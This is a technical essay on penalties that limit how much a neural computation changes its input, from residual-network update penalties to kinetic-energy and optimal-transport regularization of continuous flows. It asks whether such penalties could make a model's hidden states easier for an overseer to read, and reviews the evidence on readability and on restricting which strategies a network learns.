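# Penalizing how much a computation changes its input, as an aid to oversight

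## What a change penalty measures and what an overseer might gain from it

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate results. A change penalty is a term in the training objective that grows with how much this computation changes its input, so training favours solutions to the task that change the input less. The same idea applies to systems that work on text. When a model repairs a program, for example, the objective can add a penalty for every symbol the model changes. Researchers built most change penalties to make networks train faster, run more stably or generalize better from little data.

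The penalties could also help an overseer, a person or model that inspects another system to judge what it is doing. If each step of a computation changes its input only a little, the overseer may find the steps easier to follow. Penalizing large changes may also leave training fewer ways to reach the right output by the wrong method. Both ideas are plausible, but neither follows from the definition, and most of the evidence comes from experiments that measured speed and accuracy with no overseer involved.

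### States, updates and the penalty weight

Write $x_0$ for the input and $x_1, \dots, x_K$ for what the computation holds after each of its $K$ steps. Each of these is a state: a vector of activations in a network, or a draft when the system edits text. The difference between one state and the next is an update. Residual networks make the update explicit, because each block computes a correction and adds it to what it received:

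$$x_{k+1} = x_k + v_k(x_k).$$

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have this form too. Karkar, Ayed and colleagues (2020), in *A Principle of Least Action for the Training of Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers with a penalty on the squared size of the updates. In its simplest version the objective for one input is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \lambda \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \|v_k(x_k)\|^2 .$$

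The penalty weight is $\lambda$, and setting it to 0 gives ordinary training. As $\lambda$ grows, the same movement must improve task performance more to reduce the total loss. Eventually the network with the lowest total loss is one that leaves its input unchanged and fails at the task. Karkar and colleagues use the penalty roughly as a tie-breaker, to pick the network that moves the data least among the many that solve the task. Their sum covers only the stack of residual blocks, so the encoder before the stack and the classifier after it can transform the data without penalty.

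The residual form closely resembles Euler's method, a textbook way to solve differential equations. If a point moves with velocity $f(x,t)$, Euler's method approximates its path by short straight steps, $x(t+\tau) \approx x(t) + \tau f(x(t),t)$. Finlay, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train Your Neural ODE*, point out that a step size of $\tau = 1$ gives exactly a residual layer. Depth then corresponds to time, the state to the point's position, and the block's output to its velocity. The term "kinetic energy" in networks comes from this analogy.

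A residual network can behave differently from the differential equation it resembles, however. *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?* (Sander, Ablin and Peyré, 2022) gives a small counterexample. In a network of $N$ layers, layer $n$ adds $\theta_n^2/N$ to the state, and the weights $\theta_n$ alternate between $+1$ and $-1$. Every layer adds $1/N$, so the state rises by 1. If the weight in a differential equation instead moves linearly between the same values, it passes through zero between layers, and the solution rises by only $1/3$, however large $N$ is. Solutions of such an equation also never cross, whereas Sander and colleagues trained a 300-layer residual network whose paths do. Results about smooth flows therefore apply to a real network only where neighbouring layers do similar things, and that needs checking.

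### Five measures of change

The most direct measure is the size of a single update, $\|v_k\|$, but it means little without the length of the state being updated. An update of length 4 is large for a state of length 2 and negligible for one of length 400. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, divided each update by the length of the state it modifies. In some of their image classifiers, all trained without a change penalty, the first blocks changed the state by up to twice its length and the later blocks changed it much less. Shibata, Yano and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining*, instead penalize the angle between consecutive states of a language model. The angle doesn't depend on length, so a layer that only doubles its input scores zero.

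The path length is the sum of the sizes of all updates. The net displacement, $\|x_K - x_0\|$, depends only on the start and end points, and its square averaged over the data is the transport cost. In *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories*, Eusebi, Herzog and colleagues (2026) divide net displacement by path length, counting only what the feed-forward part of each transformer layer contributes. The ratio is 1 for a straight path and falls towards 0 when updates cancel.

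Curvature measures how sharply the path turns. Eusebi and colleagues compute it as one minus the cosine of the angle between successive updates, which gives 0 for no turn, 1 for a right angle and 2 for a reversal. *SemRF* (2026) instead squares the difference between successive steps, which also detects changes in step size along a straight line.

For text and code, the natural measure is the number of edited symbols, usually the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into the other. The distinction between route and endpoints still applies. If a model deletes a paragraph and later restores it, the first and last drafts are identical, although the edits along the way may total hundreds of symbols. The count also doesn't track meaning. Changing `<` to `<=` inserts one character but can alter what a program does, while renaming a variable throughout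 changes many characters without affecting the program's behavior.

### A point that travels four units

A small example shows how far these measures can disagree. A point has to get from (0, 0) to (4, 0), and the whole journey lasts one unit of time. With $K$ steps, each step lasts $1/K$, so the velocity during a step is $K$ times the update. Kinetic energy is squared velocity summed over time (without the physicist's factor of one half), which works out as

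$$\sum_{k} \|K v_k\|^2 \cdot \tfrac{1}{K} = K \sum_k \|v_k\|^2 .$$

*Optimal Control for Transformer Architectures* (2025) uses this kind of scaling, with $M$ steps of size $T/M$ and a penalty on the squared velocity at each step.

| Route | Largest update | Path length | Sum of squared updates | Kinetic energy | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 | none |
| Four steps of 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 16 | none |
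| Detour: up 2, across 2, across 2, down 2 | 2 | 8 | 16 | 64 | two right angles |
| Three steps of 0, then one of 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 64 | none |

The two direct routes follow the same line to the same place, but splitting the trip into four equal steps cuts the sum of squared updates from 16 to 4. With $K$ equal steps it would be $16/K$. Comparing networks of different depth on the unscaled sum therefore makes the deeper one look gentler just because it takes more steps. Kinetic energy stays at 16 however many equal steps there are. For a network of fixed depth, the choice between the two quantities hardly matters, because they differ by the constant factor $K$, which the penalty weight can absorb.

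The detour leaves the distance from start to end at 4, so a penalty on that distance alone would not detect it. Path length doubles, kinetic energy quadruples, and curvature reflects both corners. The unscaled sum is 16, the same as for the single direct jump, so it detects the detour only when compared with a direct route that has the same number of steps.

The last route has the same kinetic energy as the detour, although the point never leaves the straight line, because kinetic energy rises with uneven pace as well as with wandering. Shibata and colleagues found something like this in practice, where many open-weight language models barely turn the state in their middle layers and then turn it sharply at the end. A high kinetic energy could therefore mean that a computation is roundabout or that it makes most of its change late, and an overseer would need path length or curvature to tell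 which.

For given endpoints, the penalty is smallest when the path is a straight line traveled at constant speed, as Finlay and colleagues explain. *Distribution learning via neural differential equations* (2025) proves that straight lines are best for any fixed assignment of starting points to end points. Here the minimum is 16, the squared distance between the endpoints. In training the endpoints are rarely fixed, so the penalty also influences where points finish. Optimal transport theory addresses this problem by studying how to move one distribution onto another with as little total movement as possible.

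### Weight decay and penalties toward an original model

Weight decay, a common training term, looks similar to a change penalty but measures something else. In its original form, as given in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026), it adds $\lambda\|W\|^2/2$ to the loss, where $W$ stands for the network's weights. This term doesn't depend on the input, whereas a change penalty depends on what the network does to actual data. *Weight-norm Criticality* (2026) notes that where a network normalizes its activations, weight decay can keep shrinking the weights while the output stays nearly the same. In that case, the weight decay term falls while a change penalty on the output barely changes.

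Developers who fine-tune a model often add a penalty for drifting from the original, measured on its weights or its output probabilities. That penalty compares two models, whereas a change penalty compares successive states inside one model. A fine-tuned model identical to its original has zero drift, even if both change every input far more than necessary. A change penalty also applies to a network trained from scratch, which has no original to drift from.

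### Readability

Overseers of language models currently rely on the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Between written tokens, the computation passes through hidden states that people cannot simply read. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) measures the longest chain of computing steps that avoids any readable state. A change penalty does not shorten this chain. Thirty layers are equally deep whether their updates are tiny or large, and under the paper's rules an activation vector counts as opaque however little it differs from its neighbour. If the penalty helps oversight, it must do so by making the hidden states easier to read.

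*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) shows what evidence is needed to argue that a hidden state is readable. DiffusionGemma is a Google DeepMind model that revises a block of text over repeated passes and hands dense vectors from each pass to the next. Its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the comparable Gemma 4 model if those vectors are opaque, but 1.1 times if they are readable. Restricting the vectors to tokens with a probability of at least 3 percent caused no drop on capability benchmarks, and the remaining tokens were usually guesses at nearby parts of the final text. The paper also distinguishes understanding a snapshot of the computation from using the snapshots to reconstruct how the model got to its output. Smaller updates might help with either.

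One can then test the first hope by checking whether an overseer reads the states of a penalized system more accurately than those of an unpenalized system that performs the task equally well.

The condition "at equal task performance" is important here. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) reports eight training runs that differed only in initialization and data order. Three failed to converge, and because broken models can be "deceptively legible", the paper separates the runs by quality before computing any legibility score. An excessive change penalty would produce such a model, in which every state looks like the input because the model has barely changed it.

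"More accurately" needs a stated test. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) has a good one for written reasoning, in which a separate monitor sees the chain of thought but not the final answer and has to predict a property of the model's behaviour. The same design works for activations if the monitor has to predict more than the eventual answer. When updates are small, a late state is already close to the final one, so a lens (a tool that turns a hidden state into a prediction over words) might recover the answer earlier without revealing anything about how the network found it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) makes a related distinction between legibility, whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage, whether all the reasoning needed for the output is there. A penalty could improve legibility without changing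 coverage.

The comparison to imitate is probably the one in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers forced most of a transformer's weights to zero and compared it with a dense model that had the same pretraining loss. The smallest circuits sufficient for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller in the sparse model. The researchers call circuit size only a proxy, and they spent about a researcher-day on each of several circuits to check that a person could understand it. Their constraint acts on weights, so the result suggests a way to test the readability claim but doesn't directly support it.

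A convincing result would hold across several seeds, tasks and tools, not just for one favourable pair of models, and preferably with an overseer who does not know the answer. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to plant quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small language models, and tuned the variants to show each quirk about equally often. The quirk was still much easier to recover with interpretability tools from some variants than from others, and the ranking of methods changed with the quirk, the tool and the architecture. If accuracy did not rise, or if the gain vanished once performance was equal, that would count against the claim.

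Accuracy could even fall, because the movement helps predict errors. Eusebi and colleagues fed eleven features of the path and the model's stated confidence to a simple classifier that predicts errors. Across nine language models, this lowered the error rate among retained answers, averaged over all levels of abstention, by up to 21 points compared with confidence alone. Paths that led to wrong answers tended to curve and double back. A penalty that straightens every path might remove this sign of error, though nobody seems to have tried it.

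### Restriction

The second claim is that the penalty makes some strategies unavailable or unlikely, where a strategy is the internal procedure a system uses to produce its outputs.

"Unlikely" is the more realistic half. Suppose strategy A has the lower task loss, $L_A < L_B$, but needs more change, $C_A > C_B$. The objective favours B once

$$\lambda > \frac{L_B - L_A}{C_A - C_B}.$$

If A's change is 16, B's is 4, and A's loss is 0.12 lower, the two score equally when the penalty weight is 0.12 / (16 − 4) = 0.01. Below that weight, A has the better total objective. Above it, B does, but training could still produce A because it does not always find the best solution. Ruling out A would require a hard limit on change and an argument that no version of A fits under it.

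There is good evidence that training settings can change a network's strategy while its outputs stay correct. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. With the same training set, small changes to hyperparameters and initialization led some networks to learn an algorithm called the Clock and others to learn one called the Pizza, while some ran several algorithms in parallel. This makes the restriction claim credible, but it doesn't show that a change penalty would have such an effect.

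A direct test would train many networks with and without the penalty on a task with known alternative strategies, inspect the internals of each network to see which strategy it uses, and compare how often each strategy appears at equal accuracy. If a strategy appeared in 40 of 100 ordinary networks but only 2 of 100 penalized ones, that would be strong evidence that the penalty restricts which strategies networks learn. Unchanged frequencies, or the same procedure reappearing with smaller activations, would be evidence against this.

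Researchers would have to fix the list of strategies beforehand, because the answer depends on how finely they divide them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single abstract algorithm underlies the different circuits, and on that view a switch from Clock to Pizza restricts very little. A list useful for oversight would separate, for example, solving a problem from retrieving a memorized answer, but the definition of a change penalty doesn't guarantee that retrieving the answer changes the input more than solving the problem does.

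## Kinetic-energy and optimal-transport penalties on continuous flows

The theory of change penalties is most complete for continuous flows. In a continuous flow, a network assigns a velocity to every position and time, and each data point $x$ moves with that velocity from time 0 to time 1:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = f(z,t), \qquad z(0) = x.$$

Moving every point of a dataset in this way turns one distribution into another. Researchers use flows mainly to generate data: they train a flow that carries images to Gaussian noise, then run it backwards from fresh noise to get new images. A numerical solver follows each path in short steps and evaluates the network at least once per step, so winding paths take more compute. Most of the methods below are meant to reduce that compute, and the others are meant to make tuning easier or improve planning. None was designed for readability, so we have to infer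 what they imply for an overseer.

### Why the task loss leaves the path open

Suppose a flow should carry the data to a standard normal distribution with density $q$. The usual task loss is the negative log-likelihood of the data, where

$$\log p(x) = \log q(z(1)) + \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} f(z(t),t)\,dt .$$

The first term is high when the point lands near the centre of the normal distribution. The divergence in the second term is the rate at which neighbouring points spread apart, so this term lowers the likelihood when a flow crowds points together. Without it, training could send every image to the centre. The sum depends only on the map from start to finish, so two flows with the same map have the same likelihood whatever routes their points take.

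Even the map is not unique. If two-dimensional data already follow the standard normal distribution, a flow that leaves every point in place has the best possible likelihood, but so does one that rotates every point by 90 degrees about the origin, because the rotation leaves the distribution unchanged. In *Optimal and Diffusion Transports in Machine Learning*, Peyré (2025) states more generally that infinitely many velocity fields produce any given evolution of a distribution, since one can always add motion that doesn't change the distribution.

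The two flows have different kinetic energies. In the quarter turn, a point at distance $r$ from the centre travels $\pi r/2$ in one unit of time, and $r^2$ averages 2, so the kinetic energy is $(\pi/2)^2 \cdot 2 \approx 4.93$. The flow that does nothing has kinetic energy 0, so adding the penalty with any positive weight breaks the tie in its favour.

### The cheapest map and the lowest-energy flow

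In the 18th century Gaspard Monge asked how to rearrange a mass of material with the least effort. In the version that matters here, effort is squared distance. Given a starting distribution $\rho_0$ and a target $\rho_1$, Monge's problem is to find the map $T$ that carries one to the other at the lowest transport cost:

$$W_2^2(\rho_0,\rho_1) = \min_{T} \int \|x - T(x)\|^2 \, d\rho_0(x).$$

Brenier's theorem guarantees exactly one best map whenever the starting distribution has a density. On a line, this map keeps points in their original order.

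Monge's problem involves only where each point starts and ends, while a flow also includes the path between them. In 2000, Jean-David Benamou and Yann Brenier connected the two by proving that the lowest kinetic energy of any flow from $\rho_0$ to $\rho_1$ equals the lowest transport cost. They also proved that the flow with the lowest energy moves each point $x$ to $T(x)$ in a straight line at constant speed.

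In outline, the proof first bounds the kinetic energy from below. As with the point that traveled four units, a path's kinetic energy is at least the squared distance between its endpoints. Averaged over all points, the kinetic energy of a flow is therefore at least the transport cost of its map, which is at least the cost of the optimal map $T$. To reach this bound, a flow must move each point $x$ to $T(x)$ in a straight line at constant speed. These paths must not collide, because a velocity field allows only one velocity at each place and time. Suppose the paths of two distinct points $x$ and $y$ met at some time $t$ strictly between 0 and 1. Then $(1-t)(x-y) = -t\,(T(x)-T(y))$. Taking the inner product of both sides with $x-y$ gives a positive number on the left but zero or less on the right, because the optimal map satisfies $\langle T(x)-T(y),\, x-y\rangle \ge 0$. This is a contradiction,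 so the paths do not meet at any such time.

The penalty is practical because it doesn't require knowing the optimal map or pairing up points in advance. Adding the squared speed along the simulated paths to the loss is enough to favour that map.

The result also limits what an overseer could learn from a flow that reaches the minimum. Its halfway state is $(x+T(x))/2$, which the overseer can already compute from the input and output. And since the velocity at time 0 is already $T(x)-x$, the network has to determine the whole displacement in its first evaluation, and the later steps only carry it out. The path is as simple as possible, but kinetic energy doesn't measure the computation the network does to find $T(x)$.

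### From N(0, 1) to N(3, 4)

A one-dimensional case shows all the quantities at once. Let the start be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the target normal with mean 3 and variance 4, so that the standard deviation has to double. The increasing map between them is

$$T(x) = 3 + 2x .$$

A point at $x$ moves by $3+x$, to $3+2x$. Since $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average squared displacement is $9 + 1 = 10$. *Recent Advances in Optimal Transport for Machine Learning* (Fernandes Montesuma, Ngolè Mboula and Souloumiac, 2023) gives a formula for such cases: the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. This also gives $3^2 + 1^2 = 10$. The map $3-2x$ reaches the same target but reverses the order of the points, and its average squared displacement is 18. No continuous flow on a line could produce this map, because the points would have to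 pass through one another.

At time $t$, a point that started at $x$ is at $(1-t)x + t(3+2x) = 3t + (1+t)x$. Halfway, the distribution has mean 1.5 and standard deviation 1.5. The velocity field is $f(z,t) = (z+3)/(1+t)$. For example, a point that starts at 1 has velocity $4/1 = 4$ there and velocity $8/2 = 4$ when it arrives at 5.

Training usually penalizes the flow for missing the target instead of requiring it to reach the target exactly. Let the loss be $\lambda$ times the kinetic energy plus the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the result to the target, which measures mismatch and is 0 when the two distributions agree. The mean then ends up at $3/(1+8\lambda)$ instead of 3. This is 2.78 when $\lambda = 0.01$ but only 0.33 when $\lambda = 1$, where the flow barely moves the data.

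### RNODE

Finlay and colleagues turned the theory into a training method called RNODE, short for regularized neural ODE. They started from FFJORD, an earlier flow model that trains on likelihood alone. FFJORD uses an adaptive solver, which shortens its steps wherever the path is hard to follow, and training tends to make the paths harder. For one image the RNODE loss is

$$-\log q(z(1)) - \int_0^1 \operatorname{div} f\,dt + \lambda_K \int_0^1 \|f\|^2 dt + \lambda_J \int_0^1 \|\nabla f\|_F^2\, dt .$$

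The first two terms are the negative log-likelihood, and the third is the kinetic energy. The fourth involves the Jacobian $\nabla f$, the matrix of derivatives of the velocity with respect to position. Its squared Frobenius norm is the sum of its squared entries, which is large when neighbouring points move very differently.

Finlay and colleagues add this fourth term for two reasons. First, a point's acceleration is $\nabla f \cdot f + \partial f/\partial t$, so even a slow flow can swerve if the Jacobian is large. Second, the kinetic-energy term straightens paths only for the training images, so the flow can still be irregular elsewhere. The second reason also matters for oversight, because an overseer probably most needs to follow a system on unusual inputs, and low kinetic energy on the training data doesn't guarantee straight paths for those inputs.

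The two penalties don't have the same optimum. In the Gaussian example, the Jacobian of the flow with the least kinetic energy is $1/(1+t)$, which is never zero, so adding a Jacobian penalty would lead training to a slightly different flow. Both penalties take little compute, because the kinetic energy needs one dot product per evaluation and the Jacobian estimate reuses a quantity that FFJORD already computes for the divergence. Finlay and colleagues set both weights to 0.01 and started from a flow with zero velocity.

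On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, training time fell from 68.5 to 24.4 hours. The likelihood stayed at 0.97 bits per dimension, which is roughly the number of bits the model needs to encode each pixel value, so lower is better. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, training time fell from 91.3 to 31.8 hours, while the likelihood worsened slightly, from 3.36 to 3.38. On 64-by-64-pixel ImageNet pictures, FFJORD failed to train because its solver's steps became too small for the computer's arithmetic, whereas RNODE finished in 64.1 hours.

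We can't attribute all of these savings to the kinetic-energy term. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the penalized models trained with a simple fixed-step solver, while the unpenalized ones used the slower adaptive solver. The penalties made fixed-step training possible, since an unpenalized MNIST model with fixed steps broke down just before its 50th pass through the data. But in the same experiment, either penalty alone kept the Jacobian norm under control, and the Jacobian penalty alone also reduced how far points traveled. The speed-up comes from a smoother flow in general, which small movement is one way to achieve.

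### Penalizing higher derivatives

If the goal is to help the solver, one can penalize what slows it down more directly. A solver of order $m$ can take long steps where the $m$-th time derivative of the path is small. Kelly, Johnson and colleagues (2020), in *Learning differential equations that are easy to solve*, therefore penalize

$$\mathcal{R}_K = \int_0^1 \left\| \frac{d^K z}{dt^K} \right\|^2 dt .$$

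With $K=1$, the term is the kinetic energy, which is zero only if nothing moves. With $K=2$, it is the squared acceleration, which is zero for any straight path at constant speed, however long. With $K=3$, it is zero even for a path with constant acceleration. For $K \geq 2$, the term measures irregularity regardless of distance, so it is not a change penalty in the sense used here.

Kelly and colleagues compared their method with RNODE on MNIST. In the table, the number of evaluations is how many times the adaptive solver calls the trained network.

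| Model | Training hours | Bits per dimension | Evaluations | Kinetic energy | Squared acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, adaptive solver in training | 35.8 | 1.033 | 149 | 73.6 | 3596 |
| RNODE, adaptive solver | 22.9 | 1.049 | 104 | 34.7 | 46.6 |
| RNODE, 8 fixed steps | 11.1 | 1.048 | 97 | 34.8 | 39.3 |
| Kelly and colleagues, adaptive solver | 54.7 | 1.039 | 92 | 36.2 | 22.9 |
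| Kelly and colleagues, 8 fixed steps | 27.1 | 1.046 | 98 | 36.3 | 26.0 |

With the adaptive solver, RNODE used 30 percent fewer evaluations and made the likelihood score about 1.5 percent worse. The higher-derivative penalty used 38 percent fewer and made the score 0.6 percent worse, but training took 50 percent longer than with no penalty because the derivatives take a lot of computation. RNODE is the better choice when training needs to be fast, and the higher-derivative penalty is better when the trained model needs to run fast.

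The kinetic-energy column shows that RNODE cut the energy by slightly more than half. The penalty of Kelly and colleagues cut it almost as much, although it does not penalize distance. This suggests that most of the energy RNODE removed came from swerving and uneven speed, and that the points still traveled about as far. A change penalty may therefore not make a model do less, as an overseer might hope, because a large drop in the penalty can come almost entirely from a smoother route.

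The savings were larger on records of intensive-care patients, where evaluations fell from 281 to 90 and the loss rose by 8 percent. In this task the model has to match measurements at many times along the path, so the intermediate states matter as well as the final one. In a test on digit classification, the solver needed nearly the same amount of computation on new images as on training images. This eases Finlay and colleagues' worry about irregular paths off the training data, at least for images of the same kind. The penalty did not usefully improve generalization.

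### The JKO scheme

*Taming Hyperparameter Tuning in Continuous Normalizing Flows Using the JKO Scheme* (Vidal, Wu Fung and colleagues, 2022) addresses how to choose the penalty weight. If the penalty is too strong, the flow stops near its starting point, as in the Gaussian example, and if it is too weak, the path is again undetermined. The right weight depends on the dataset.

Their remedy is to keep the weight fixed and repeat the training. The JKO scheme, named after Richard Jordan, David Kinderlehrer and Felix Otto, starts from the current distribution $\rho_k$ and finds the next one by solving

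$$\rho_{k+1} = \arg\min_{\rho}\; \lambda\, W_2^2(\rho_k, \rho) + \mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\text{target}}).$$

Each round trains a new block of the flow, and the penalty applies only to the distance from the previous round's result. In the Gaussian example with $\lambda = 1/8$, the first round moves the mean from 0 to 1.5, the second to 2.25 and the third to 2.625. The remaining gap to the target halves every round and is below 0.1 after five. With a larger $\lambda$, the flow needs more rounds but approaches the same target. The full path no longer uses the least kinetic energy, because the steps shrink as the flow nears the target.

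Vidal and colleagues measured sample quality with a statistical distance called MMD², where lower is better. They varied a weight $\alpha$ on the task loss, so a small $\alpha$ means a strong penalty. On a two-dimensional checkerboard pattern, a single flow scored between 0.0358 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.0013 at $\alpha = 50$, whereas five JKO rounds scored between 0.0005 and 0.0009 for all four weights. Five rounds produce five networks, which could explain part of the gain, but size alone doesn't seem to account for it, since five small networks with 265 parameters in total scored 0.0011 on the checkerboard and a single network with 365 parameters scored 0.0027. On a pinwheel pattern with $\alpha = 50$, however, the single flow did better. Vidal and colleagues don't report solver evaluations, so their results can't be compared directly with RNODE's.

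*Normalizing flow neural networks by JKO scheme* (Xu, Cheng and Xie, 2022) also trains a flow block by block, mainly to save memory and computation. *Flow-based generative models as iterative algorithms in probability space*, a 2025 review, contrasts this with end-to-end training, where a single objective trains all the blocks together. *Neural Sampling with Reweighted Normalizing Flows via the Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao JKO Scheme* (2026) lets each step of the scheme change the weight of points as well as their position, and penalizes both changes.

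Block-by-block training may be more useful to an overseer than straight trajectories. Each block has its own loss, so the overseer can say what the block was supposed to achieve and measure how close it came before looking at the next. A flow trained end to end has no such loss for its intermediate distributions. Nobody appears to have tested whether block-by-block training helps a person or a model understand the computation.

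*Conditional Normalizing Flows for Forward and Backward Joint State and Parameter Estimation* (Lagunowich, Tong and Schiavazzi, 2026) comes closest to showing readable intermediate states. Its flow is a stack of separate layers, trained with a penalty on the distance between the outputs of neighbouring layers and a term that pulls every intermediate output towards the final distribution. On a toy dataset of two interlocking half-moons, plots of the data after each layer show a smoother transition with the penalty. These two-dimensional plots are the only evidence of readability, and the paper does not test what a reader could infer from them. The extra terms made five of six predictions about a simulated vehicle slightly more accurate, but made five of six about a simulated epidemic less accurate.

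### Rectified flow

Rectified flow straightens paths without penalizing movement. It first pairs starting points and end points at random, and a network learns to predict the velocity along the straight line between each pair. Where these lines cross, the network can only learn their average velocity, so the resulting flow bends. The second stage, called reflow, runs this flow from many starting points, records where each one ends up, and trains a new flow on the straight lines between these pairs.

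In the Gaussian example, the average squared distance between randomly paired points is $9+1+4 = 14$. The first flow already has the optimal map $3+2x$, but it doesn't follow the optimal path. By a formula Peyré gives for Gaussians, the variance at time $t$ is $(1-t)^2 + 4t^2$, so the standard deviation shrinks from 1 to 0.89 before growing to 2, and the kinetic energy is $14-\pi \approx 10.86$. The lines joining the new pairs $(x,\,3+2x)$ don't cross, so a single reflow lowers the energy to the minimum of 10.

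*ReSFlow* (2026) states that every reflow lowers both the transport cost and the curvature of the paths. The aim is speed. According to *Setting Things Straight* (2026), near-straight paths are critical to the method's efficiency because they need fewer sampling steps. *Flow Straight and Fast* (2022), which introduced the method, ends by compressing the flow into the single step $z_1 = z_0 + v(z_0, 0)$. The drawback for oversight is that a one-step model has no intermediate states between input and output to inspect, apart from those inside the network itself.

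Straight paths can also be longer than necessary. In the quarter turn, every point could move to its end point in a straight line instead of along the arc. These lines never cross, and the kinetic energy falls from 4.93 to 4. The squared acceleration is then zero, and another reflow would change nothing. But the motion is still unnecessary, because the cloud looks the same at the end as at the start. Only a penalty on the size of the movement favours the flow that leaves every point where it is. Straightness is therefore a poor substitute for a change penalty meant to discourage unnecessary computation.

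It is also unclear how much of reflow's success comes from straightness. *Straighten Viscous Rectified Flow via Noise Optimization* (2025) trained flows with different kinds of pairs and different amounts of repeated data, and concluded that removing crossings can't fully explain the success. Reflow also makes learning easier by giving the network fixed pairs that an earlier model has already linked, and by reusing each path at many time points. Similarly, if a penalized model turned out to be easier to read, researchers would have to rule out other changes in the training as the cause.

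### Temporal straightening

Wang, Bounou and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Straightening for Latent Planning*, apply a similar idea to a different kind of path. Their system turns each video frame into a vector and learns to predict the next vector from the current ones and an action. To reach a goal, it searches for actions whose predicted end state is close to the vector of a goal image. The path here runs through successive moments in the world, whereas the flows above move a single data point. If $z_t$ is the vector for frame $t$, the added loss is

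$$1 - \cos\big(z_{t+1}-z_t,\; z_{t+2}-z_{t+1}\big),$$

the curvature measure from the previous section applied to frames.

The penalty is meant to improve planning by gradient descent. When paths curve, two states can be close together as vectors even though many actions separate them, which misleads the search. With a pretrained image encoder and a small trainable layer on top, the penalty raised the success rate in a U-shaped maze from 44 to 94 percent when the system planned all its actions in advance. It also raised the rate from 70 to 77 percent in a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block. With an encoder trained from scratch, the penalty produced no gain on the same block-pushing test.

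Wang and colleagues also tried an ordinary change penalty, the squared distance between successive vectors. On the block-pushing task it didn't improve planning, and larger weights generally made planning worse. They point out that a strong penalty can make the vectors of different states collapse towards the same value. In a flow, the required end distribution works against this collapse, but a learned encoder can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its vectors, without otherwise changing how it represents the scene. Shrinking doesn't change the angle between displacements, which probably explains part of the difference in results, though the comparison covers only one task and one type of encoder.

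In the mazes, straightening also made the distance between a state's vector and the goal's vector match the smallest number of steps to the goal, so a person could read the agent's progress from a single number. Before straightening, the distances were misleading. Wang and colleagues also trained a decoder that turned the vectors back into recognizable images, which they used to check that the vectors held enough information for planning. They did not test whether straightening made the states easier for an overseer to interpret.

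In *Control-Geometry Straightening for Sampling-Based Latent Planning*, Fu and Ning (2026) found that the effect of adding the angle penalty to another planning model varied by environment. Their alternative matches the angles between displacements to the angles between the corresponding actions, so the path stays straight while the agent keeps its direction and turns when the agent turns. It raised success rates by up to 12.6 percentage points over the version with temporal straightening. An overseer might also prefer such a path, because a bend can mark when the agent starts doing something else, and a penalty on all bends would make that moment harder to find.

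## Penalties on the updates of residual networks

A residual network takes only one step per block, whereas a flow can take as many small steps as its solver needs. Training tends to make the later updates small even without a change penalty. A penalty on the updates strengthens this tendency, which may explain why it often reduces accuracy only slightly.

### Refinement without a penalty

Jastrzębski and colleagues explain the tendency with a first-order approximation. If a block receives the state $x_k$ and adds $v_k$, the loss, seen as a function of the state, becomes

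$$L(x_k + v_k) \approx L(x_k) + v_k \cdot \nabla L(x_k).$$

Training lowers the loss, so it favours updates that point against the gradient of the loss. In image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, updates did so on average, most clearly in the later blocks. A small update in a later block is therefore roughly a step that reduces the loss.

Penalizing the updates could help an overseer who wants to credit each block with its share of the drop in loss. The error of a first-order approximation to that share grows with the square of the update's length. If the loss has curvature 1 along the update, the error is 0.5 for an update of length 1 but only 0.005 for one of length 0.1. Smaller updates would make the approximation more accurate, as long as the loss doesn't also become more sharply curved.

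In two of the four architectures, deleting the first block from a trained network ruined its predictions, while deleting almost any later block made little difference. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks build new features and later blocks adjust them. The contrast was weaker in the original ResNet and a wider version of it, which have extra convolution layers between groups of blocks. Those layers seem to build many of the features, and a penalty that covers only the residual blocks would not apply to them.

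The late adjustments mainly affect borderline images. Jastrzębski and colleagues looked at images whose classification would flip if a probability changed by less than 10 percent, and found that the next block corrected a good share of the errors among them. They also ran the last block of a 110-layer network 20 extra times, scaling down its output to keep the state from exploding. Accuracy on the borderline test images rose from 43 to 53 percent, but there were only about 51 such images, so the gain is roughly five images.

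### The least-action objective

Karkar and colleagues first trained ordinary nine-block classifiers from many initializations and found that the networks that moved the data less had higher test accuracy, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The initialization can affect movement and accuracy separately, so this correlation doesn't establish that less movement improves accuracy. To test that, they added a penalty on movement to the training objective and named the method after the principle of least action in physics.

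The penalty is the sum of squared updates given earlier and covers only the residual blocks between the encoder and the classifier. On MNIST, the encoder's two convolutional layers turn a 784-pixel image into 6,272 numbers, and the blocks keep that size so that one can subtract each state from the next.

Karkar and colleagues wrote their aim, the least movement that still solves the task, as a constrained problem:

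$$\min \; C = \sum_{x}\sum_{k} \|v_k(x_k)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{task}} = 0 .$$

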